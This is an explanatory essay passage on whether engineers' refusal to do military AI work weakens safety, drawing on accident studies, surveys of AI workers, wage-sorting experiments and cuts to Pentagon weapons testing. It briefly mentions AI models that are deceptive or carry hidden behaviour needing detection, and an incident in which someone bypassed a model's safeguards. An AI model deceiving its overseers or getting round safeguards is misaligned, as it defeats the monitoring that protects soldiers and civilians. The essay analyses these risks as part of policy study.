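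There is some evidence that customers remember a refusal. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Pentagon officials hesitated over a deal with Google in early 2026, partly because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The deal still went ahead. Their hesitation also shows that a reputation for walking away can be a drawback, because customers may prefer a supplier with fewer scruples.

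Turner also rejects Hassabis's case for earning the trust of Google's leaders. Turner points out that Hassabis had his "seat at the table" for every contract in the dispute, yet the employees who objected got no binding concession. He asks when insiders would win one if they could not do so on such a clear question.

One contract is weak evidence about what insiders can do. Turner grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though he describes Google's terms as "near the floor of what I imagined possible". He also grants that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The failure to win contract terms is also weak evidence about whether a safety engineer can get a faulty sensor replaced, which may require only a sympathetic manager.

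Resigning has not had obvious results at Google either. The contract stood after Turner left in June 2026. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. If negotiators do not know why someone resigned, the resignation gives them little evidence that his pledges are serious.

Turner does not want safety to depend on who resigns, because he concludes that principled people do not reliably stand firm. He would rather it depend on binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, laws.

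## The case that authority matters more than who takes the job

Turner wants laws and auditors instead of resignations, which is close to the third view of refusal, that safety depends on who has the authority to stop or change a project. On this view, most competent professionals could keep a project safe if they had that authority and clear rules for using it, so the consciences of individual staff matter little.

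Some of the evidence comes from accidents and near misses in organisations staffed by skilled, well-meaning people. Pentagon officials also argue that only an elected government has the right to decide how its armed forces use AI.

### How competent people let accidents happen

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the crews were well trained, and an Air Force radar plane was controlling both flights.

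In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace the accident to gaps in coordination between people who were mostly following instructions. The Black Hawk helicopters had special permission to enter the area before the fighters had searched it for hostile aircraft. Nobody told the fighter pilots, who had heard from almost everyone that no friendly helicopters would be there. The helicopters also used a different radio frequency, which commanders thought was safer because the helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. But the commanders gave the fighter pilots no procedure for talking to the helicopters.

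Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Commanders control pilots, pilots control aircraft, and each level has to keep the one below within limits, such as never firing on a friendly aircraft. Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that anyone who controls something needs an accurate picture of its current state and feedback to keep that picture accurate. Without it, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

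According to testimony that Leveson and her co-authors cite, helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them. They said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown. Without the power to order radios, more conscientious pilots could hardly have done more.

Individual judgement still mattered that day. The lead fighter pilot made one quick visual pass, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and fired without waiting for the required approval. His wingman had not identified them and did not say so. A more careful pilot in either plane might have saved 26 lives.

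The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a less simple case of experts without authority than it first appears. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the cold only hours before. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for ten years and rejected the usual story that NASA's managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to a schedule.

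Vaughan found that the seals had been a known problem for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers analysed the damage and added a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the risk as acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Engineers as well as managers accepted more and more erosion, which she described as "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

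This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a project safer by joining it. A safety-minded recruit would have seen the same analyses and successful landings as everyone else, and might well have also concluded that nothing was wrong. A recruit who believed that would have had no reason of conscience to object.

But authority would not have helped much either while the engineers thought the seals were acceptable. A veto could have saved the crew only at the end, when the engineers were worried but lacked the data to persuade NASA that launching was unsafe. If NASA had required them to show that a launch in such cold was safe, they could not have done so with the data they had, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

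Dulac and his co-authors describe how safety work weakened again before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Budget cuts and pressure to launch reduced the effort put into safety. Accidents usually come some time after such cuts, so for a while the cuts seem harmless and managers make more of them. One remedy the authors suggest is to have outsiders enforce safety standards so a project's own managers cannot relax them to meet a deadline.

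The political scientist Scott Sagan found that even a president's authority can fail if he does not know what is happening. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force launched a long-range missile from California on a test flight over the Pacific. Officers had scheduled the test before the crisis, but crews had since put nuclear warheads on the nearby missiles. Leaders in Washington were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know about the launch, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

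Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads and mistaken the test for an attack. Sagan said nobody in the responsible organisations had thought this through, as Connor reported in *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. The people who could have stopped the test did not know about it, and those running it had an approved plan and no order to stop.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the history of US nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents. One holds that good organisation can prevent serious accidents even in hazardous work, and its supporters point to US aircraft carriers. The other, Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, holds that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in unforeseeable ways and trouble spreads quickly. Sagan's conclusion is closer to Perrow's. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma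 with nuclear weapons*, he says that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and attributes them to limits on how safe any organisation can be.

An extra safeguard can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) explains that if the bomber had hit the radar, commanders might have taken the silence for a Soviet attack.

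Dulac and his co-authors think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only backups of this kind. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. The disagreement matters for refusal because Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. If he is right, and some military AI fits his description, neither experts nor regulators could make it safe enough. An objector who wants the project cancelled would then have the best case. If Leveson and her colleagues are right, good controls could make the project much safer, but somebody has to design them.

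### Who should set the limits

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, that a company that added its own rules to those Congress had passed would be making a decision that belonged to elected government. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

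"We want guardrails," Michael said, but he wanted them tuned for military work. He thought it absurd to sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's job. One of his examples was a swarm of drones approaching a base too fast for people to react. He said the department already had rules for such cases.

Michael said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws on surveillance and its own policies on autonomous weapons, and had invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. But it would not promise a company never to do certain things. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said, adding that any unlawful use would be the military's responsibility. Anthropic replied that the new wording would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

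Michael has a good point about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and people who like Anthropic's limits might dislike the next supplier's. But his argument is stronger against companies that sell a model and restrict its use than against people who turn down a job. An engineer who declines leaves the government free to do whatever the law allows. Even a company's terms are only an offer, which the government can reject, as it did with Anthropic's.

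The argument also assumes that elected representatives have set the limits. Michael could say that the surveillance laws had been through "the democratic process", but the rules he cited on autonomous weapons were the department's own, which it can generally rewrite without a vote in Congress. Amodei thought the law had not "caught up" with some of the dangers, and said in an interview quoted by Pirate Wires that AI companies were the ones seeing the technology "on the front line". His claim about the companies' expertise could be true even if they have no right to make the rules.

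Lawyers also doubt the standard of "any lawful use". Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) finds it especially worrying given how the Trump administration approaches its international legal obligations. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) says that the gaps in governing military AI predate this administration and that contracts cannot fill them. In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to write limits into the annual defence bill. Anyone who accepts Michael's argument should presumably welcome limits from Congress, even if they resemble the ones Anthropic wanted.

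The government can also use export controls to control AI companies. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael said that Anthropic once refused to withdraw a model after the government learned that someone had bypassed its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. If his account is right, officials can act very quickly once they know about a problem.

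Heidy Khlaaf partly agrees with Michael. She is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and used to be a systems safety engineer at OpenAI. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies had power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". But her concern covered the companies' targeting recommendations as well as their guardrails. A military that rejects a company's usage terms may still rely on that company's model to help choose targets.

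A contract document describing versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates" also alarmed Khlaaf, who thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract.

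Part of her concern is technical. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) reports her view that large language models are inaccurate and perform poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data, and that war's unpredictability makes this worse. Giving the state control may settle who is responsible for a bad strike, but it does not make the model more accurate.

### Someone has to notice the hazard

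In Walkerton, Canada, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed 7. The government had earlier closed a water-testing laboratory, according to Dulac et al. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the relevant ministries, so officials could no longer oversee the water supply properly. Pentagon officials could be in a similar position if they had full legal control over a model on a classified network but nobody who could tell when it was being deceptive. The third view is therefore no reason to be relaxed about the cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office.

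Leaders also need their subordinates to be honest. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Sagan, officers at a base in Montana rigged their nuclear missiles so they could launch them without Washington's authorisation. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Washington had complete formal authority over the missiles, but in practice that authority depended on the consciences of the people who handled them.

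In a few jobs, one person's judgement may decide the outcome. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov was one of three officers who voted on whether a Soviet submarine should fire a nuclear torpedo, and he voted against it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an engineer in the Soviet air defence forces, suspected that a warning of American missiles was false and waited for confirmation before passing it on. It was lucky that both men had accepted military jobs that many objectors would refuse.

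In the example of Maya, the safety specialist, her careless replacement finds 5 faults and would save 4 lives under managers who fix 80% of reported faults. Maya would save only 1.5 under managers who fix 10%, so authority matters more than expertise with these numbers. But if the replacement found only 1 fault, he would save 0.8 lives under the attentive managers, fewer than Maya would save under the inattentive ones.

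The more authority safety staff have, the more it matters who they are, because Maya's advantage over her replacement grows with the share of reported faults that managers fix. If a reform made managers act on warnings, an expert's refusal would therefore do more harm, whereas the third view suggests that the refusal would hardly matter.

On US Navy aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailors can stop something dangerous, such as a landing, but that authority doesn't let them make policy. A similar rule could let a military tester halt the use of a faulty AI tool while elected officials decide what the military may use AI for. Researchers observed the Navy's rule in peacetime, when a captain can delay flying without much harm. In a war, commanders would probably be much less willing to let a tester switch off a tool they were relying on.

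## Who turns down military work, and are they the safety experts?

Maya, the safety specialist deciding whether to work on a targeting tool, is an invented example. Whether military AI loses people like her depends on how many AI workers turn down military jobs and whether safety specialists do so more often than other engineers. A fair amount of evidence covers AI workers in general, though much of it is several years old, and very little covers safety specialists.

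### What AI workers have told surveys

In 2018 Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, after thousands of employees signed a letter against it. Three surveys from 2019 to 2021 had mixed results, although many commentators had concluded from Google's decision that Silicon Valley would not work with the military. All three surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are not a guide to opinion today.

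For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in the spring of 2020 and got 160 responses. About 38% felt positive about working on a DoD-funded AI project, 39% felt neutral and 24% felt negative. Only a small fraction felt extremely negative, and slightly more felt extremely positive. The title quotes one respondent's best reason for taking such work and another's best reason for refusing it.

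People's willingness to take part depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary contracts to each person and asked whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing (86%). Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat, 8 were willing (42%). The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but people were clearly more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

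When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to refuse, 59% of respondents mentioned causing harm. Others disliked the paperwork or the limits on publishing. A growing foreign threat would have made 40% of those who felt positive more willing, but only 9% of those who felt negative. Such a threat might therefore do little to win over objectors.

*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a larger survey than the one by Aiken and colleagues. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed software engineers at defence contractors and large technology companies, along with graduates of leading computer science departments. Of the respondents, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but the overwhelming majority were comfortable with uses such as auditing payments or organising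 supplies.

Few of those surveyed seem to have been pacifists. Nearly 90% thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, according to Executive Gov (2022). At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But CSET points out that people who are uncomfortable with such work don't necessarily refuse it. The Pentagon paid for the research, according to the study plan *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

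Opposition looks much stronger in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% on military logistics.

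The difference from the CSET survey is more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from where these researchers worked. Most worked in universities, but those in industry disliked autonomous weapons almost exactly as much. "An AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract" could be a weather forecasting project, whereas a lethal autonomous weapon picks targets and fires on its own.

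Most of the more recent surveys cover different questions or different people. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found much less enthusiasm for government funding of military AI than for health care or education. Their questions covered public spending but not which jobs people would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed national security practitioners, who already work in the field.

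| Survey | When people answered | Responses | Response rate | Main result on military AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 58% strongly oppose work on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% | 24% feel negative about DoD-funded AI work |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |
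| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | Weaker support for funding military AI than health care or education |

The response rates are low enough that the results could be skewed. Aiken and colleagues left national defence out of some invitations and found no discernible difference in how many people replied, which is mildly reassuring. But about 99 of every 100 people RAND contacted did not respond, and their views could have moved the results in either direction.

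In the older questions, military work is also a separate project that an engineer can decline to join. That describes Project Maven better than the 2026 contracts for general-purpose models, because some engineers can avoid contributing to those contracts only by leaving the company. People who would happily have turned down a project in 2020 might not be willing to give up their job.

### How many objectors would refuse?

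Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of each technology what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it. Among those who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. These groups made up 55% and 31% of everyone who answered the question about these weapons.

Actual resignations over Google's 2026 Pentagon contract have been much rarer. The comparison is rough, since the contract covers far more than autonomous weapons and a count of departures doesn't include threats to resign. Still, survey respondents can say they would resign without having to follow through.

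Counting resignations also misses people who quietly avoid military work. Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. For the battlefield contracts, the most common answer was to avoid working on the project. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about an engineer who asks to stay on another team, or a graduate who never applies to a defence company. So many more people probably refuse lethal projects than the handful who resign in public, but far fewer than say they would.

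Some researchers are freer to refuse military work than others. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) urges AI researchers to turn down military collaborations, but accepts that junior researchers have less freedom to do so than tenured professors, and that foreign students may run extra risks if they protest. If sought-after people can act on their objections more easily, military projects could lose scarce skills faster than common ones. Alignment researchers with several job offers might then refuse more often than other engineers, even if they disapproved no more strongly.

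### Who takes jobs that others think immoral

Economists have studied the same kind of sorting through wages. If enough people think a job is immoral, employers should have to pay more to fill it, and the people who mind least should end up doing it. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776 about opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable and very well paid. In 1996 Robert Frank found higher pay in occupations and firms that people considered less socially responsible.

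Those jobs might have paid more for other reasons, as Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) point out in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. To find out whether conscience itself explains the higher pay, they combined Swiss wage records with two laboratory experiments.

To analyze the wage records, they first asked 177 students to rate how immoral 20 industries were, including weapons manufacturing, tobacco and gambling. They then compared the ratings with the hourly pay of 32,638 workers, adjusting for factors such as age, experience and industry size. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another (a typical gap between industries) paid about 15% more.

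The researchers had picked those industries themselves and worried that they might have unconsciously favoured their own theory, so they asked assistants who did not know the research question to pick 50 industries. The difference in pay fell to 7% when students rated the new list and 9% when a broader sample of the Swiss population did. Some of the remaining difference could still come from features of the jobs that the researchers did not measure, and we can't infer from it what an American AI engineer would demand for working on weapons.

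The first experiment began with a test of honesty. Each of the 240 participants privately saw the roll of a computerised die and reported a number to a partner. A higher number earned the participant more money. But if the partner believed a lie, the partner lost money and a UNICEF donation shrank by the cost of treating one child for malaria. About a quarter (66) lied for gain.

The participants then competed for work over 15 rounds, in groups of six. In every round they named the lowest wage they would accept, and those who asked for the least got the jobs. The job differed between groups only in the advice given. In some groups, workers gave a client honest advice. In the others, they recommended the one option out of ten that would cost the client money and reduce the UNICEF donation, while assuring the client it was the best choice.

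The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest one paid between 1.5 and 3 francs more. People who had lied about the die were 26.6 percentage points more likely than the others to get the dishonest job, but no more likely to get the honest one. Over a fifth of the people who had not lied for gain refused to name a wage for the dishonest job in any of the 15 rounds.

The people who refused could have been trying to protect the donation, since a client got no bad advice if the adviser's job stayed empty. Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 354 participants, to rule this out. Each round had four jobs, and a computer filled any that people refused, so refusing could not reduce the number of harmful jobs done. Workers in the harmful version had to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show Americans. They also had to move donations from a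 gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun regulation.

A worker could, however, pay 0.20 francs to reduce the donations moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40, which the computer never did. Anyone who cared only about reducing harm should therefore have taken the job and paid, much as Maya should join when her replacement would be careless. But people who had not lied about the die were still 21.5 percentage points less likely to end up in the harmful job, even though it again paid more than the alternatives. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations.

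Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid being involved in immoral work and care less about changing the outcome. If they are right, many objectors resemble George, the chemist in Williams's example. Telling them that somebody worse will take the job may not persuade them, because keeping the job empty was not their reason for refusing.

The people who stayed away were also the most likely to do good once hired. Across the harmful jobs and a beneficial version in which the money moved the other way, people who had not lied for gain paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for people who had lied. This fits the worry that refusal leaves dangerous work to less careful people.

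But overall, workers paid for the better outcome about 34% of the time in the harmful jobs and 17% in the beneficial ones. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for taking a bad job. A workplace that repels conscientious people can evidently still get some conscientious behaviour from the people who do join.

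The experiments measured people's scruples but not their skill. Someone who refuses to lie about a die may not know how to find a fault in a targeting tool. Nearly everyone would also think it wrong to cheat a malaria charity, whereas more AI workers in the CSET survey felt positive than negative about DoD work. Conscience might therefore sort people less sharply in military AI than in the laboratory, at least outside the most lethal projects.

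### Do objectors stay away, or does the job change them?

Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked for an employer with DoD-funded research felt more positive about such work, especially if they had worked on a project directly. They may have approved of the military before taking the job (selection) or come to approve of it while doing the work (socialisation).

Some selection clearly happens. Almost 20% of the defence-industry engineers in RAND's survey had served in the armed forces, compared with under 2% of those in Silicon Valley, Executive Gov reported. Working in the defence industry probably didn't cause that difference. Schneider and colleagues also tested their participants' honesty before offering them any work, so the dishonest job cannot have caused the dishonesty they measured.

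Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, did fieldwork in the late 1980s at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. He found a good deal of socialisation there, which he described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). The weapons scientists he met included liberals as well as conservatives, and many had come for the interesting physics rather than out of enthusiasm for bombs.

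In Gusterson's account, weapons scientists at Livermore learned on the job to see nuclear weapons as a way of preventing war. Secrecy drew them closer to their colleagues and made it harder to talk about their work with outsiders. Taking part in a nuclear test was something like an initiation ceremony. The scientists he studied there had all taken the job, so his evidence cannot show how many physicists never applied because they objected to the work.

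If military projects have few objectors because objectors stay away, someone like Maya would bring a view the project lacks. If instead the job changes people, she might lose that view within a few years, which is close to MacAskill's worry about corruption by colleagues. She might still keep her skill, because a safety engineer can come to believe fully in a weapon and still insist on testing it properly.

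### Are the objectors safety experts?

Zhang and colleagues came closest to an answer, because they asked about both military work and AI safety. They asked respondents how familiar they were with safety research, defined as research on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. About 15% of those who answered called themselves "very familiar" with it, and the questionnaire's example of that level was having worked on the topic.

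The published tables break down attitudes to military AI by where people had studied and whether they worked in a university or a company, but not by how well they knew AI safety, so they cannot show whether safety researchers object more often than other researchers. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the authors could not release the full data without breaking privacy promises.

In the survey, researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support an ethical review of risky work before publication. This may hint that they are also more likely to refuse military work, perhaps because they worry more than their colleagues about how people will use AI. But supporting a review is a much smaller step than turning down a job, and a safety researcher could favour the review and also want to make military models safer.

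Most objectors are probably not safety experts. Roughly 74% of the researchers opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 15% were very familiar with safety. Even if that entire 15% opposed the work, they would be only about a fifth of the opponents. People also don't need expertise to object. In a Morning Consult poll of American adults published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force.

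Objectors may still hold a disproportionate share of safety expertise. Even if safety specialists are a small part of the opposition, they could refuse military work more often than everyone else, which would leave too few of them among the people willing to do it.

There are reasons to expect safety experts to turn down military work more often than other engineers. Someone who chooses a career preventing harm probably thinks about harm more than most people. Just over 40% of respondents to the CSET survey said a stronger DoD commitment to safety would make them more willing to work on its projects. If safety specialists care most about that commitment, Hegseth's tolerance of "imperfect alignment" may deter them more than it deters other engineers.

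But specialists who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to take military jobs, because somebody has to monitor the models. There may be few such specialists. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk, such as AI causing human extinction, and 4% named alignment and control. About 11% named malicious use, and one of these respondents listed armed forces among the "bad actors". Researchers who worry about misuse may well object to military AI, but they don't necessarily know how to detect a deceptive model.

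The claim may not apply to system safety engineers and the Pentagon's independent testers, since many of them chose defence work long ago. If conscientious refusal deprives military AI of any safety expertise, it is most likely expertise in alignment research from civilian companies.

The protests of 2026 do not show whether the people who refuse military work are the safety experts. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, but the number of signatures does not show how many signers worked on safety. The people known to have resigned came from several specialities and are too few to establish a rate of resignation.

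### What different refusal rates would do

Suppose 100 safety specialists and 1,000 other engineers are qualified to work on military AI, so specialists make up 9.1% of the total. If half of the specialists and a fifth of the other engineers refuse, 50 specialists and 800 others remain, and the specialists' share falls to 5.9%. If a fifth of each group refuses, the share stays at 9.1%.

More generally, multiply the starting ratio of specialists to other engineers by

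(1 − share of specialists who refuse) ÷ (1 − share of other engineers who refuse).

With refusal rates of 50% and 20%, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The project starts with one specialist for every 10 other engineers and ends with one for every 16. The table shows other possibilities and what they would mean for an employer with 10 or 80 safety posts to fill.

| Who refuses | Specialists left | Other engineers left | Specialists' share | Empty posts out of 10 | Empty posts out of 80 |
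| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth of each group | 80 | 800 | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Half the specialists, a fifth of the others | 50 | 800 | 5.9% | 0 | 30 |
| Half of each group | 50 | 500 | 9.1% | 0 | 30 |
| A tenth of the specialists, a fifth of the others | 90 | 800 | 10.1% | 0 | 0 |

A fall in safety specialists' share of the willing engineers is a different problem from a shortage of specialists. When half of each group refuses, the specialists' share stays at 9.1%, but an employer with 80 safety posts cannot fill 30 of them. When specialists refuse more often than others, their share falls, but an employer that needs only 10 has five candidates for each post. If specialists are more willing than other engineers to do military work, perhaps because they want to keep the models under control, refusal raises their share.

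Refusals could lower the quality of an employer's hires even if it has plenty of candidates. If half the specialists refuse regardless of skill, about five of the ten best will be among them, and the employer will have to hire less skilled people instead. The loss might be minor for routine testing but serious if only a few people could detect hidden behavior in a model and most of them refused.

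Refusal rates also depend on the project. Nearly all of the same 100 specialists might agree to work on disaster relief, while most might refuse to work on a targeting tool. The shortage would then be worst where a mistake is most likely to kill someone, even if the military had enough safety staff overall.

All the refusal rates in the table are invented, because none of these surveys or experiments measured how often safety specialists turn down military work compared with other engineers. They also didn't measure whether the specialists who refuse are better at their jobs than those who accept. A useful survey would ask AI staff what they specialise in and whether they have ever turned down a particular military job. It would have to count alignment researchers and system safety engineers separately, because the two groups might give opposite answers. To tell whether refusal leaves posts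 empty, researchers would also need to know how many safety posts the military and its suppliers are trying to fill.

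## Is military AI short of safety expertise, and why?

There seems to be no public count of safety posts in military AI. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has examined two Pentagon offices that are supposed to catch unsafe systems: DOT&E, the independent testing office, and the "Responsible AI" team in the department's AI office. Both were short of staff in early 2026.

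Claim 3 was that when objectors decline a job, it stays unfilled or goes to someone less skilled. Examples of unfilled safety jobs are easy to find, but there is little evidence that objectors turned them down.

### Cuts to independent testing

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut civilian staff and stop work that was redundant or not required by law. His order reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times. By September the number had risen to 45, or 36% of the original total. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) breaks the posts down by area.

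| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 rows add up to only 89 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies.

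Press counts of the cut differ, partly because reporters counted different things. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, filled or not, and left out military officers. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* explains that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported a fall from 118 civilians to 30. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that the whole staff fell from about 94 to 46, but its 46 included 15 people in uniform. The starting figures of 118 and 94 are harder to reconcile with GAO's and may come from different dates.

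DOT&E had 265 weapon programmes on its oversight list in fiscal year 2024, or about 2.1 for each authorised civilian post. In fiscal 2025 it had 173 programmes and 45 posts, or about 3.8 per post. These averages are rough, since the posts include administrators and some programmes need far more attention than others. But the "action officers", who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare, or both.

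The list shrank partly because some programmes had finished testing and the services had cancelled or merged others. DOT&E also removed some that it decided no longer needed its oversight, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many of those it would have kept with a full staff.

DOT&E's coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier of acquisition", a purchasing route meant to get new technology into service faster. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route to avoid realistic tests. The staff cuts may not be the main reason for the low coverage, though, because the law doesn't explicitly put these programmes under DOT&E.

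The remaining staff also had fewer resources. Hegseth ended all contractor support, including from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which keeps the department's test data. Action officers then went about two months without access to the data. They also had less of the secure workspace where they read classified material, which they must do to oversee any secret AI project.

DOT&E's senior deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Action officers without supervisory rank now do the deputies' jobs on top of their own. If authority matters more than who takes the job, this loss of rank could be as serious as the loss of experts, because a junior officer who finds a fault may struggle to get a general to act on it.

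GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Much of the warning comes from the remaining action officers, who have an interest in a bigger office but also know best which programmes they don't have time to look at.

The public is now less likely to find such a case. DOT&E has withdrawn its annual reports from its public website, including old ones that had been there for years. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics see the withdrawal as an attempt to escape scrutiny.

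### The department's case for fewer testers

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He also argued that slow purchasing is dangerous because troops have to fight with whatever they already own. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The delays he complained about are real, and they matter for safety because a safer drone can't protect anyone in a war that ends before it arrives. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) put the average expected wait for a first usable version at about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes, up from 10 years in 2019.

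It is less clear that testers cause the delays. GAO describes testing as often the "canary in the coal mine". A programme starts with unrealistic promises, tests show that the weapon falls short, and the schedule slips while engineers fix the design. A smaller testing office would find fewer of these problems in time, but the weapon would still have them. GAO thought the department could go faster by involving testers earlier.

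Another defence of the cuts is that DOT&E mostly oversees tests that the Army, Navy and Air Force run. Hegseth's order left the services' own test organisations in place, so a programme that drops off DOT&E's list may still be tested thoroughly. But the service running the test usually wants the weapon, and Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it did not trust the services' own reports. In November 2025 Hegseth told the department to reduce test oversight further.

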